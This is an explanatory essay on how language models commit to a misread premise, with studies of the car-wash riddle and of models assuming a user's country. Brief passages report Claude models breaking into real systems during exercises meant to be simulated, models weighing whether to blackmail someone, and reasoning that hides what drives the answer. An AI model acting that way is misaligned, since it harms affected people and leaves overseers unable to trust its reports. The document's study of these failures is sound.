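# How AI models misread an ambiguous premise and reason consistently from the mistake

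## What it means to reason well from a misread premise

People rarely give a large language model all the information it needs to answer a question. They may not specify which place they mean, what year it is, or whether a computer system is live or only a practice copy. The model then fills the gap with an assumption, often without mentioning it. If the assumption is wrong, the rest of the reasoning can be orderly and confident but still lead to a wrong answer. Suppose someone planning a walk in Perth, Scotland, asks how many hours of daylight Perth gets on 21 June. The model takes this to be Perth in Western Australia. It reasons that June is winter there and the city lies at about 32 degrees south, so the day lasts roughly ten hours and the walker should bring a torch for the evening. This is correct for Western Australia, but the day in Perth, Scotland, lasts about seventeen and a half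 hours.

A *premise* is something the reasoning takes as given, whether or not anyone stated it. A *reading* is one of the interpretations that an ambiguous or incomplete input allows. Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. The daylight answer is valid but unsound. It has *internal consistency*, meaning that the model's statements agree with one another, so someone who checks it line by line finds nothing to correct.

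### Errors that look alike

In the Perth case the premise is ambiguous because its words fit two places. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) treat a sentence as ambiguous when something follows from one reading of it but not from another. For example, if "John and Anna are married" means that they are married to each other, it follows that they are a couple, but this doesn't follow if it means only that each has a spouse. When nine people judged what followed from such sentences, their agreement was slight (0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). It rose to 0.67 after the researchers rewrote the sentences to allow only one reading. People also accepted the true readings as possible 96.7% of the time when they saw them written out. Much of the apparent disagreement came from people silently picking different readings.

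A missing premise differs slightly from an ambiguous one. Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024), in *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, give the example "Don't spend too much", which has one reading but leaves out what the listener should not spend. They treat ambiguous sentences as a subset of underspecified ones. A model can list two Perths and compare them, but there is no such short list for what is missing from "How long will it take me to get there?", so the model has to ask, look up the missing details or make up a default.

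A user can also supply a false premise. The question "Since Perth is the capital of Australia, which embassies are there?" has only one sensible reading, but it contains a mistake, so the model has to correct the user rather than ask which Perth they mean. Finally, a model can make an error in the reasoning itself, for instance by picking the right Perth and then subtracting sunrise from sunset incorrectly. Rechecking the steps has a fair chance of catching that error but almost no chance of revealing that the model picked the wrong Perth.

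A model that picks the wrong reading can look the same from outside as a model that knows only one reading. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. They define a question's world ambiguity as the number of correct answers it has, and its model ambiguity as the number of those answers that a given model knows and can produce. A model that knows only the 2016 film has no alternative to consider, so telling it to ask when in doubt will have no effect, whereas a model that knows both films and names one actor has chosen a reading, even if it doesn't say so. Larger models in their tests could produce more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of the full set.

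### Why generation favours commitment

*Commitment* is the point after which a model treats one reading as settled and builds on it. The way these systems produce text pushes them towards it. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how a model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the preceding tokens to estimate a probability for every possible next one. The system then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The text available to the model at each step is its *context*, which includes what the model has already written. So once the model has written "in Western Australia", that phrase is part of the input for every later word, and nothing marks it as a guess.

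Ordinary generation also has no way to remove the phrase. The model can write "wait, perhaps the user means Scotland", which would begin *self-correction*, in which a model finds and repairs its own error, with or without new evidence from outside. But the sentences about Australia stay in the context and continue to influence what the model writes next. The psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, list revisability among the features that distinguish one medium from another. A letter writer, for example, can strike out a sentence before anyone sees it. A model has no such private draft, because although its reasoning may be hidden from the user, all of it remains in the model's context.

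One exception can occur in a long run of an *agent*, a model that acts through tools over many steps and reads the results, when software replaces the older context with a summary. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during exercises that were supposed to be simulated. One of these models' claims about its situation changed abruptly after such a replacement.

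An experiment in *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) shows how a model's own earlier sentences can influence its answer. The researchers gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. For each of 40 questions, they chose one case in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They took the model's *written reasoning*, the step-by-step text it produces before its answer (also called chain of thought), and cut it off after each sentence in turn. They then pasted each piece under the same question without the hint and let the model finish 100 times. The more of the old reasoning the model was given, the more often it gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint still affected the answer through the sentences the model had written under its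 influence. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it was given a hint. Since the model didn't mention the hint in the chosen cases, the experiment also suggests that written reasoning may not report everything that drives the answer.

Two papers from 2026 try to locate when a model commits to an answer or action, but not when it commits to a reading. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines commitment as the earliest point before the answer appears at which the model prefers its eventual answer by a set margin and does not switch afterwards. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measures what the model would do if forced to choose at successive points in its reasoning, across 1,276 decisions. The average probability of the action it eventually took rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. Good reasoning would narrow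 in the same way, so the rise alone does not indicate a fault. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* also points out that a model can commit early to a wrong answer. Models also seem to settle questions that they could leave open. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), only 9 of 72 replies about ambiguous social situations kept the uncertainty.

### Keeping more than one reading

Probability theory gives a standard for what a model should do with an ambiguous input. It should consider each reading, work out the answer under it, and weight that answer by how likely the reading is:

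$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{input}) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid \text{input}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid r, \text{input})$$

Here $r$ runs over the readings. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) apply this by generating several clarifications of a question, adding each one to the question, collecting the model's answers, and averaging the resulting distributions. Their example is "Who is the president of this country?", which leaves both the country and the date open. The readings must be mutually exclusive and together cover every possibility. Otherwise the sum counts some probability twice or misses it. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) instructs a model to list only premises that cannot be true together and that each lead to a different answer.

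Suppose the question about daylight is 90% likely to mean the Australian city, because it is much larger, and 10% likely to mean the Scottish one. The model is sure how much daylight each city gets. Weighting each answer by the probability of its reading gives 90% to ten hours and 10% to seventeen and a half. A model that chooses Australia and ignores the Scottish reading gives 100% to ten hours.

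Hou and colleagues measure total uncertainty as entropy and split it into how much the answers differ between clarifications and how much doubt remains once a clarification is chosen. For Perth, the total is about 0.47 bits, and practically all of it comes from the ambiguity. Ignoring the Scottish Perth removes that uncertainty, even though the model has gained no evidence. The model can then report its confidence in the astronomy accurately and still badly overstate its confidence in the answer.

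A model should not blend its answers, because the weighted average of the two day lengths, 10.75 hours, is right for neither place. If a mistake would do little harm, it is sensible to answer for Australia, the likelier reading, and state that assumption. A clarifying question might just be a nuisance. But the model should keep the 10% chance of the other reading in mind, so that it can reconsider if relevant evidence turns up.

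Let A be the Australian reading and B the Scottish one, with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of A. The conversation continues, and the user gives a distance in miles, complains about midges and asks about a walk after dinner. Suppose that each of these cues is three times likelier to come from someone going to Scotland, and that they are independent once the destination is fixed. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by one third each time:

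$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{cues})}{P(B \mid \text{cues})} = \frac{9}{1} \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The probability of A falls from 90% to 75%, then to 50%, then to 25%. No single cue would have overturned the Australian reading, but the three together make Scotland more likely.

Now suppose the model explains each cue away as it comes: some Australians think in miles, Australia has midges, and people everywhere go out after dinner. The mistake is hard to see because all these remarks are true. A cue that is three times likelier under B still turns up under A, so the model can usually find an innocent explanation. But treating each cue as neutral discards the evidence and multiplies the odds by 1, so after three cues the model is still 90% confident in A.

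The arithmetic has two weak points. If the cues are not independent (say the user copied all three from one guidebook), they should shift the probability less. A model can also stretch a reading until it fits anything. "A Scot who has moved to Western Australia" predicts the miles and perhaps the other cues. But there are far fewer such people than ordinary visitors to Australia, so this reading should have started well below 90%. A model that switches to the stretched reading halfway through and keeps the old probability overstates how likely that reading is, whether or not its reasoning mentions the switch.

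### Two senses of grounding

*Grounding* is the connection between a model's premises and the actual situation. Coelho Mollo and Millière count five uses of the word in the study of minds and machines, and two are relevant here.

The older philosophical worry is about how symbols connect to things in the world. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this connection referential grounding and argue that some language models have it, even some that learned from text alone. The problem with Perth is different, whether or not they are right. A model's word "Perth" may refer to real cities while its premise that this user means the Australian one rests on no observation. To ground such a premise in observation, the model needs something like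 the location of the user's phone, or a clock if the question is what day it is.

The other sense is agreement between speakers. Clark and Brennan observe that uttering a question is not enough to ask it. In a conversation they recorded, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says "no". The two don't both believe he has asked his question until she answers. Clark and Brennan call uttering the question "presentation" and establishing that it has been understood "acceptance". People continue until they both believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Checking usually takes little effort. When one speaker mentions a young gentleman from the park, the other replies "Joe Joe Wright you mean?" The walker could have checked by asking "Perth in Scotland?"

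People also leave things out more or less on purpose. Clark and Brennan argue that speakers try to keep down the total work both sides do, and that saying something incomplete and letting the listener help often takes less work than saying it perfectly. Someone who types only "Perth" is relying on that help. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) noted, citing earlier research, that dialogue systems of the time usually guessed what the user meant without checking.

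A fluent guess also makes the misreading harder to notice. Clark and Brennan point out that a fitting reply is evidence of understanding, and people generally accept it and move on. In a Marx Brothers exchange they quote, a woman asks Chico where she can get hold of him, and he tells her that he is very ticklish. She can tell at once what went wrong. The reply "About ten hours" gives the walker much less sign of a misreading. "About ten hours, since June is midwinter in Western Australia" would let them object immediately, so a model that states its premise at least gives the user a chance to correct it.

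The two kinds of grounding can support each other. In an example from *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), someone points at a flower and calls it a dahlia, which settles a word between two people and ties it to a thing. But one kind can also be present without the other. A user and a model may agree on a date that is wrong, or a phone may correctly report that its owner is in Glasgow when the owner is asking about Perth, Australia, where a cousin lives.

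### Tests for a misread premise

Since a misread premise leaves the steps of the argument intact, researchers need other ways to find it. One is *resampling*, which means running a model again from a chosen point in a transcript, often after an edit, to see whether its behaviour changes. In the Perth example, researchers could cut the transcript just before the first mention of Australia and generate a hundred continuations. If nearly all of them place Perth in Australia, the question itself (with whatever the model learned in training) produces the misreading. If half place it in Scotland, the original answer was partly chance, and the model committed to it in the sentence that named the country. Researchers could then add the remark about miles and count again.

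Macar and colleagues argue that a single transcript cannot settle such questions, because it is only one of many the model might have written. They also found that an idea the experimenter deletes may come back a few sentences later, so they kept removing it and counted the attempts until it stayed away. *Thought Anchors* (2025) reports 100 reruns from each sentence of correct and incorrect solutions. Sentences that made a plan or dealt with uncertainty affected the outcome more than sentences that calculated or recalled a fact, which is roughly what one would expect if the important decisions are about what the problem is.

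A stronger intervention is a *prefill*, in which the experimenter writes the first words of the model's reasoning or answer and the model continues from them. If the experimenter writes that the user means Perth in Scotland and the model then answers correctly, the model had the knowledge and only its premise was wrong. This does not show that the model would have found the right premise unaided.

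A prefill that fails to change anything is harder to interpret. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into the reasoning of models that were deciding whether to blackmail someone. Sentences that were handwritten or borrowed from elsewhere mostly had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model could plausibly have produced at that point had much larger effects. Handwritten insertions made no visible difference even to the text right after them in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for the model's own sentences. So if a model ignores a doubt that someone else wrote for it, the same doubt might still have changed what it did if it had raised the doubt itself. Anthropic also cautions that an edited transcript still contains the model's earlier behaviour, so some of what the model does next may just continue that behaviour.

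The third method compares a judgement made in context with one made on the same evidence alone. Anthropic showed separate copies of a model individual tool results from an incident, without the history, and asked whether each result pointed to a real system or a simulated one. It then compared their answers with what the model had written during the run. If the copies read the evidence correctly, the model was able to interpret it, but something in the history interfered.

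Context can contain good reasons for reading a cue differently, so a gap between the original model's reading and the isolated copy's does not by itself prove bias. On its own, a mention of miles suggests Britain, but it is much weaker evidence if the user has already booked a flight to Western Australia. The comparison is also uneven if the isolated copy has to answer a direct question while the original model only remarked on the matter in passing during a task. A model that says nothing about a cue may have misread it or may not have considered it. To find out which, an experimenter can stop the original run and ask the same question with the history still in place, although Anthropic found that the answers then depended on how it worded the question.

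## The car-wash question and answers fixed before the reasoning starts

In February 2026, people began sharing chatbots' answers to a simple question about washing a car. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) gives the question as "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 100 meters away ..." The answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash, but most chatbots said to walk.

The riddle was circulating by 13 February. Punto Informatico's *Chatbot in crisi* reproduces an X post from that day whose author was trying out a question seen elsewhere. Researchers usually trace the riddle to a Mastodon post of 15 February, which put the car wash 50 metres away and reported that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all chose walking.

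In *I want to wash my car*, a poll of about 50 models by the software company Opper AI, 36 of 49 votes went to walking. GLM 5's reasons for walking were that starting an engine for such a short trip wears it, that reversing out and driving over takes about as long as walking, and that walking is better for the environment. These are good reasons for someone who only has to get themselves somewhere 50 metres away. The mistake is the premise that the person, rather than the car, needs to get there.

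IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* reports that some people defended the models by arguing that the question leaves too much out. The user never says where the car is, and walking would be right if it were already at the car wash. But the user could then hardly drive there without a second car, so the option of driving more or less implies that the car isn't there yet. People also get the question wrong, though less often than most models. For Opper AI's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a survey firm asked 10,000 people the question, and 71.5% correctly chose driving.

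### 210 answers from one small model

Jo put the question to Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that anyone can download, under five sets of standing instructions. The first was empty, and the second gave the model the role of an adviser. The third added a required answer format called STAR (Situation, Task, Action, Result). The fourth gave the role and a user profile, which mentioned that the car was parked in the driveway. The fifth combined the role, STAR and the profile. Jo ran each set with the model's extended thinking off and on, 20 times with random sampling and once with the model choosing the most likely word at every step.

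Of the 210 answers, 194 recommended walking, 10 recommended driving and 6 did not commit to either. All ten of the runs without random sampling ended in "walk". The sampled runs came out as follows:

| Instructions | "Walk" out of 20, thinking off | "Walk" out of 20, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 17 |
| Role | 18 | 18 |
| Role and STAR format | 20 | 20 |
| Role and profile (car in the driveway) | 20 | 17 |
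| Everything | 20 | 17 |

Telling the model the car's location made no clear difference. The STAR format produced "walk" every time, and Jo suggests that having to fill in an "Action" early fixes the answer. But the role alone already produced "walk" in 18 out of 20 runs, so this effect is a difference of two runs in each column.

Extended thinking helped a little. With it, 94 of 105 runs ended in "walk", compared with 100 of 105 without it, and nine of the ten correct answers came from runs with thinking on. When Jo initially limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, "walk" rates with thinking on were as low as 45% under some instructions, mostly because runs hit the limit before giving any answer. That effect disappeared when Jo raised the limit to 4,096 tokens.

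In one transcript that Jo describes, the model compares walking speed, weather and effort. It then writes "if the car is already parked near the car wash, maybe..." but moves on without working out where the car is, even though the answer depends on it. The final answer has "Walk to the car wash" in the Action slot.

### Looking for the answer inside the model

Jo also looked for signs that the answer "walk" was fixed before the model wrote it. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. An activation oracle is a second language model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them in plain English. Jo applied a public oracle to 22 of the runs, 16 of which ended in "walk" and 6 in "drive". Jo gave it activations from just before the answer appeared and asked, "Is the model going to say walk or drive?"

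The oracle chose "walk" in 15 of the 22 runs. On unrelated text, such as recipes and computer code, it chose "walk" only 4 times out of 23, so it doesn't favor "walk" in general. In most of the places Jo checked, both "walk" and "drive" appeared nearby, and the oracle still chose "walk" 52 times and "drive" 20 times, so it wasn't just repeating a nearby word.

But the oracle chose "walk" before 10 of the 16 "walk" answers and before 5 of the 6 "drive" answers. Jo interprets this to mean that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning sometimes overrides it late. However, the oracle's choices did not predict which answer was about to appear. They may have reflected the short distance in the passage, which goes with walking, rather than a decision. The comparison with recipes and code can't rule this out, since those texts have nothing to do with travel.

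Jo calls these results preliminary, and they have other limits. In the runs that ended in "walk", the oracle's "walk" count rose from 6 of 16 at the start of the response to 10 of 16 just before the answer, which could easily be chance. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model commits gradually or leans towards walking from the start. Jo also looked at only one layer of the network, and the oracle is very sensitive to wording. Given activations from the answer itself, it identified "walk" in 11 of 16 cases when the question named both options, but in only 2 of 16 when Jo asked what answer the model was going to give. However, Jo cites several 2026 studies that used detectors trained for the purpose and found answers in activations before the written reasoning, so the idea that an answer can form before the reasoning doesn't depend on these 22 runs.

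### Measuring early confidence and training against it

Researchers can look for early commitment without examining the model's internals. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, cut a model's written reasoning at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length. At each point they make the model answer immediately, several times, and record how often it gives its original final answer. If this share rises as more of the reasoning is included, the reasoning is probably contributing to the answer, but if it is near 100% before the reasoning begins, the model already had its answer.

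To sort the transcripts, they calculate the rank correlation between the share and the position in the text. The correlation is 1 if the share rises at every step, and they call a transcript premature if its correlation is below 0.4. This is a rough test, because a share that fluctuates at a low level also scores below 0.4, even though the model hasn't committed to an answer.

Gai and colleagues then had another model, o3-mini, look for flaws in reasoning written by two 32-billion-parameter models. On a set of commonsense questions, the premature transcripts averaged 0.47 flaws and the others 0.17. The gap was much smaller on graduate-level science questions (2.78 against 2.50) and on a set of multi-step reasoning problems (1.14 against 1.05). On the commonsense questions, the gap also appeared among transcripts that reached correct answers. With the cut-off at 0.5, 12.5% of the premature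 ones had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the rest.

Some of the reasoning that Gai and colleagues count as flawed may be sound. Their example is a question about which idea a man called James would *not* like. The model writes that James would probably favour option D and then answers A. They treat this as a contradiction, but if James would like D, that is a reason to choose another option.

They also train models to commit later. In ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind, a model attempts a problem several times and each attempt earns a score relative to the others. Gai and colleagues check each attempt at six points and record the share of immediate answers that are *correct*, $c_1$ to $c_6$. They then subtract this amount from the score:

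$$P = \eta\,(0.5c_1 + 0.3c_2 + 0.1c_3 - 0.1c_4 - 0.3c_5 - 0.5c_6)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the strength of the effect. If the share of correct answers rises evenly from 0 to 1, the bracket is −0.7, so the attempt gains 0.7$\eta$. If the model is right from the start and stays right, the bracket is zero, so the attempt gets no bonus but loses nothing, even though the paper describes $P$ as a penalty for early confidence.

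The largest gain was on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. On the hard version, a 3-billion-parameter model trained in the ordinary way solved 19.1% of puzzles at the first attempt, and one trained with the new score solved 61.1%. The share of flawed transcripts fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. Part of this gain is unrelated to early commitment, because the new score also gives wrong attempts some credit for passing through the right answer. When Gai and colleagues applied the score only to correct attempts, accuracy rose by 24 points instead of 42. On the easy version, accuracy rose from 79.2% to 81.4%. On a set of 30 competition problems, the share that a model solved at least once in 64 tries rose from 36.7% to 43.3%, or two more problems.

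In a comparison of three model sizes before this training, larger models committed to an answer early more often than smaller ones, so scale alone may not remove the tendency. The training may not help with the car-wash question, though, because a model can become confident gradually and still start from a wrong premise, as when it works through the latitude and season of the wrong Perth.

### Whether the reasoning produces the answer

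Models favour walking even when they have to answer without reasoning, which is one sign that the answer comes first. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how likely seven downloadable models were to give "walk" or "drive" as the next word, for trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Driving to the car wash is correct at every distance, but each model's preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both trips. The goal of washing the car only shifted the balance towards driving by a fairly constant amount. For the car wash, six models still chose walking at 100 metres and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh chose driving, but only because its preference for walking was weak on both trips.

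So the models take account of the car, but as one consideration among several. This fits an earlier experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026). In about a tenth of the wrong answers, the model acknowledged that the car had to be there but still recommended walking. In one, it recommended walking there and then driving through the wash bay.

The same experiment also provides the best evidence that written reasoning can change the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking in all 20 runs without the STAR format, but recommended driving in 17 of 20 runs with it. In those 17 runs, it had described the Task as something like getting the car to the car wash, and in the other three as getting the person there. Once the model has written "get your car to the car wash", driving follows easily. The profile that placed the car in the driveway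 led to only 6 correct answers out of 20, so making the model state the goal apparently helped more than giving it the missing fact.

This is a correlation, however, and a model already inclined to say "drive" might describe the task in terms of the car. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by prefilling the Task line both ways and checking whether the answer changes. The effect also varies between models, and the same format did nothing for Qwen3-8B. It also depends on the surrounding prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that STAR instructions alone gave 100 correct answers out of 100 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the same instructions inside a long commercial prompt gave between 0% and 30% correct.

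Reasoning seems to change the answer when it makes the model write down what has to be moved, and otherwise mostly to elaborate on the idea of a short trip. A question from the user can also lead the model to correct itself. When Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", it corrected nearly all of its answers in the runs without STAR. The question almost gives the solution away, so this doesn't show that the model would have found the error on its own. Jo also argues that a structured wrong answer is harder to correct, because the model recovered in only 67% of cases with STAR, but that figure represents two out of three cases.

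### Whether stronger reasoners question the premise

If models can reason about a premise once something draws their attention to it, better reasoners might check premises more often. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* with 1,200 mathematics problems containing deliberate errors, such as giving the share of German books in a library as 10% in one sentence and 20% in another. They gave the problems to 15 models, first without comment, then with an instruction to check for errors.

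Most models could find the errors but usually didn't mention them unless asked. GPT-4o pointed out 11.0% unprompted and 57.4% when told to check. For o4-mini, a reasoning model, the figures were 4.0% and 74.2%. Stronger reasoning had no consistent effect. The largest Qwen3 model pointed out 35.3% unprompted with thinking on and 24.7% with it off, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 pointed out 19.6%, compared with 40.5% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't produce long reasoning.

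These numbers count only what a model tells the user, so a model with a low score may still have noticed the error. In one problem, a girl uses a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which is 91 yards, but the problem also gives the amount she uses as 182 yards. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 noticed the conflict, went back over it several times and decided to ignore the fraction. Its answer gave a total of 364 yards and did not mention any inconsistency.

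Newer models do the same with everyday tasks. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that invite calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the problem and declined to go along with the request 54.8% of the time, GPT-5.5 45.5%, and the weakest of the 12 models 8.8%. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but went along with the request anyway in 44.0% of all cases. When the researchers took cases of this kind from four models and asked each model only about the underlying fact, such as whether slotted spoons leak, the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time.

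The overall failure rates are higher than readers should expect in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept requests that had already fooled a strong model. Stronger models generally did better on this test, which is some progress since 2025, although the two benchmarks are too different to compare directly.

### What a famous riddle can show

When Opper AI first ran the riddle on 53 models, 11 chose driving, according to TechRider's *Testul de logică care a pus în încurcătură 53 de modele AI*. Only five did so reliably when asked ten times, and GPT-5 chose it seven times. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, said the models that fail are typically small or have thinking switched off. One exception is GPT-5.2 Thinking, which recommended walking in answers that the French news site Numerama collected, according to LeBigData's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini... cette simple question ridiculise les meilleures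 IA*.

A wrong answer shows a failure, but a correct one is harder to interpret. Two of the models that chose driving in the first run, Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro, argued that walking might pollute more because it burns calories and producing food takes energy. In another poll by Opper AI, Sonar Pro gave the right reason but mentioned "the AI car wash test" by name. Once a riddle is this well known, a model can get it right by remembering or looking up the answer, so a correct answer is weak evidence of how it would handle a similar problem it had never seen.

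In *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues test models on pairs of new situations that differ by only a few words. One version of each question has a hidden requirement and the other doesn't. For example, a couch is too heavy to carry home on foot, but a lamp isn't. A model that has merely learned to prefer the cautious option will get the couch right and the lamp wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly almost every time when there was a hidden requirement, but it also acted as if there were one in 18% of the cases where there wasn't. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 92% and 31%.

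Questions of the car-wash type, where some object has to be at the destination, remained the hardest. GPT-5.4 got 47% of these right. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the ten models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. These were the versions available in July 2026.

Testing paired versions of a question also casts doubt on some apparent remedies. Wu and colleagues found that telling a model to check whether a task is feasible greatly improved its score, but every task in their main test is impossible, so a model that simply called more tasks impossible would also score higher. When Li and colleagues told four models to list the necessary conditions first, none became clearly better at telling the two versions apart, and GPT-5.4 became slightly worse. Jo's STAR result also needs a paired test, such as one where the user wants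 to walk over and buy a gift card at the car wash, because a model that had only learned to say "drive" would get that version wrong.

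## Questions that do not say which place is meant

People who see the trick in the car-wash question agree on the answer, but the correct answer to "What is the emergency phone number?" depends on where the user is. It is 112 in Spain and 911 in Mexico, and the question doesn't include the country. Questions about tax, dismissal from a job or the legal drinking age have the same problem. People leave out the place because they know where they are, but a model often doesn't have that information.

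### Deleting the place from a question

Zhang and Choi (2021) ran the first systematic test in *SituatedQA*. They needed questions that didn't name a place, which were scarce in existing collections because annotators tended to reject them as ambiguous. So they took questions that named a place and used software to delete the place name. The answer to "When was the last time states were created?", for example, is 1959 for the United States and 1 October 1996 for Nigeria. Crowdworkers checked that the answer depended on the place and supplied answers for up to two more places. The test set had 505 combinations of question, place and answer.

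Zhang and Choi tested two systems of the time, one that looked up passages in Wikipedia and one that answered from what it had learned in training. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected wording, so all the scores are low. Even the researchers scored only 34% on a sample.

| System | Correct for the place meant | Correct for any listed place |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia lookup, place left out | 6.1% | 22.6% |
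| Wikipedia lookup, place stated | 25.0% | 30.7% |
| Memory only, place left out | 7.1% | 25.1% |
| Memory only, place stated | 14.5% | 22.6% |

When the questions left out the place, most of the correct answers were correct for a place other than the one meant. This partly results from the test's design, since a system that sees the same words each time gives the same answer whether the place is Nigeria or the United States. The results for questions that stated the place are more informative, because the systems had the information they needed and still gave an answer that belonged to another place in 6 to 8% of cases.

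Zhang and Choi compared scores by country when the place was left out, to see which places the systems assumed. The lookup system got 23.8% of the American answers right, 10.0% of the Indian ones and 2.9% of those for rarely mentioned places. They conclude that the systems were heavily biased towards the United States and India. But the Indian figure is two correct answers out of 20, so only the bias towards the United States has much support. A low score can also mean that the system assumed the right country but didn't know the fact.

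### Which country current models assume

Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, measured the American default in 32 newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 44 questions, translated them into 12 languages and collected the correct answers for 49 places. Simply counting American answers would exaggerate the default, because some of them are also correct elsewhere. If someone asks in Indonesian for the legal drinking age, 21 is the right answer for both Indonesia and the United States. So they subtract the share of American answers that would be right by coincidence:

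$$B_{US} = P_{\text{observed}}(\text{US answer}) - P_{\text{expected}}(\text{US answer})$$

In the 11 languages other than English, the expected share was 26% and the observed share was 50%, an average bias of 0.24. Bias in individual models ranged from about 0 (Falcon 3) to 0.42 (Grok 4).

A response counts as American if it includes the American answer at all, so models may have misread fewer than half the questions. The largest group, 17.5% of responses, gave the correct local answer and added the American one. One model, asked in Korean for "my international phone code", replied that it depends on the location and listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan. Mor-Lan and colleagues count this as an intrusion, but a careful answer would look roughly the same.

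The clearest misreadings were the 6.5% of responses that replaced the local answer with an American one. For example, a model asked in French when the constitution was signed gave the date of the American constitution. In another 8.7%, the model chose an answer that fits both the United States and some of the places where people speak the language, such as 911 when asked in Spanish for the emergency number. That number also works in Mexico, so the response doesn't show which country the model assumed.

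Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, increased the American bias in every model family that Mor-Lan and colleagues compared. It also tended to make models treat countries that share a language more equally. They attribute both effects to tuned models listing more answers. The number of answers listed and the American bias rose together, with a correlation of 0.95. So at least part of the increase comes from models listing several countries, including the United States, which is a milder fault than assuming that everyone lives there.

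Countries with more speakers also got more than their share of answers. Among English-speaking countries, models overrepresented the United States and underrepresented South Africa, New Zealand and Australia. A tenfold larger population was associated with an increase of only 0.19 in a score where 1 means proportionate treatment.

Stating the place helps, but some models still gave the American answer when the researchers put "Locale: Mexico" in front of a question. Among the models that got more than 70% right, the more accurate ones gave the American answer in a larger share of their errors. This doesn't show that they make the mistake more often, because they also make fewer errors overall. Mor-Lan and colleagues argue that scaling up models won't remove the bias.

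### Language as a clue to the country

Someone who writes in Chinese is more likely to be asking about China than someone who writes in English, so a model should take the language of a question into account. But immigrants and foreign students often write in their own language about the rules of the country they live in, so the model shouldn't treat the language as conclusive.

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested how far models rely on it. They gave seven models 60 short phrases about public rules, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and in Mandarin. A bilingual annotator then recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers relied on. With no added instructions, the results were as follows (a few answers fit none of these columns):

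| Models' origin and language of the prompt | US rules | Chinese rules | Several countries | General principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American models, English | 29.2% | 0.4% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| American models, Chinese | 0.8% | 42.9% | 7.5% | 48.8% |
| Chinese models, English | 16.1% | 7.8% | 61.1% | 13.3% |
| Chinese models, Chinese | 1.1% | 61.7% | 18.9% | 17.8% |

Both American and Chinese models switched to Chinese rules when the prompt was in Chinese. In English, they mostly avoided choosing a single country. When Wang and Suresh told them to give only one answer, 74.5% of the answers in English relied on American rules, and 53.3% of the answers in Chinese relied on Chinese rules. In English, the Chinese models chose American rules more often than the American models did (81.1% compared with 69.6%), so the default seems to depend more on the language than on who built the model.

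Instructing American models to give one answer roughly doubled the share of their answers that relied on a single country, from 37.1% to 75.6%, even though the instruction contains no information about where the user is. So a company that tells its chatbot to be direct may cause some of these misreadings. The effect may be smaller in ordinary use, because people usually write more than a bare phrase, and an earlier message may mention a city or a currency. Wang and Suresh also note that they can't separate the effect of language from that of translated wording or of hidden instructions in commercial systems.

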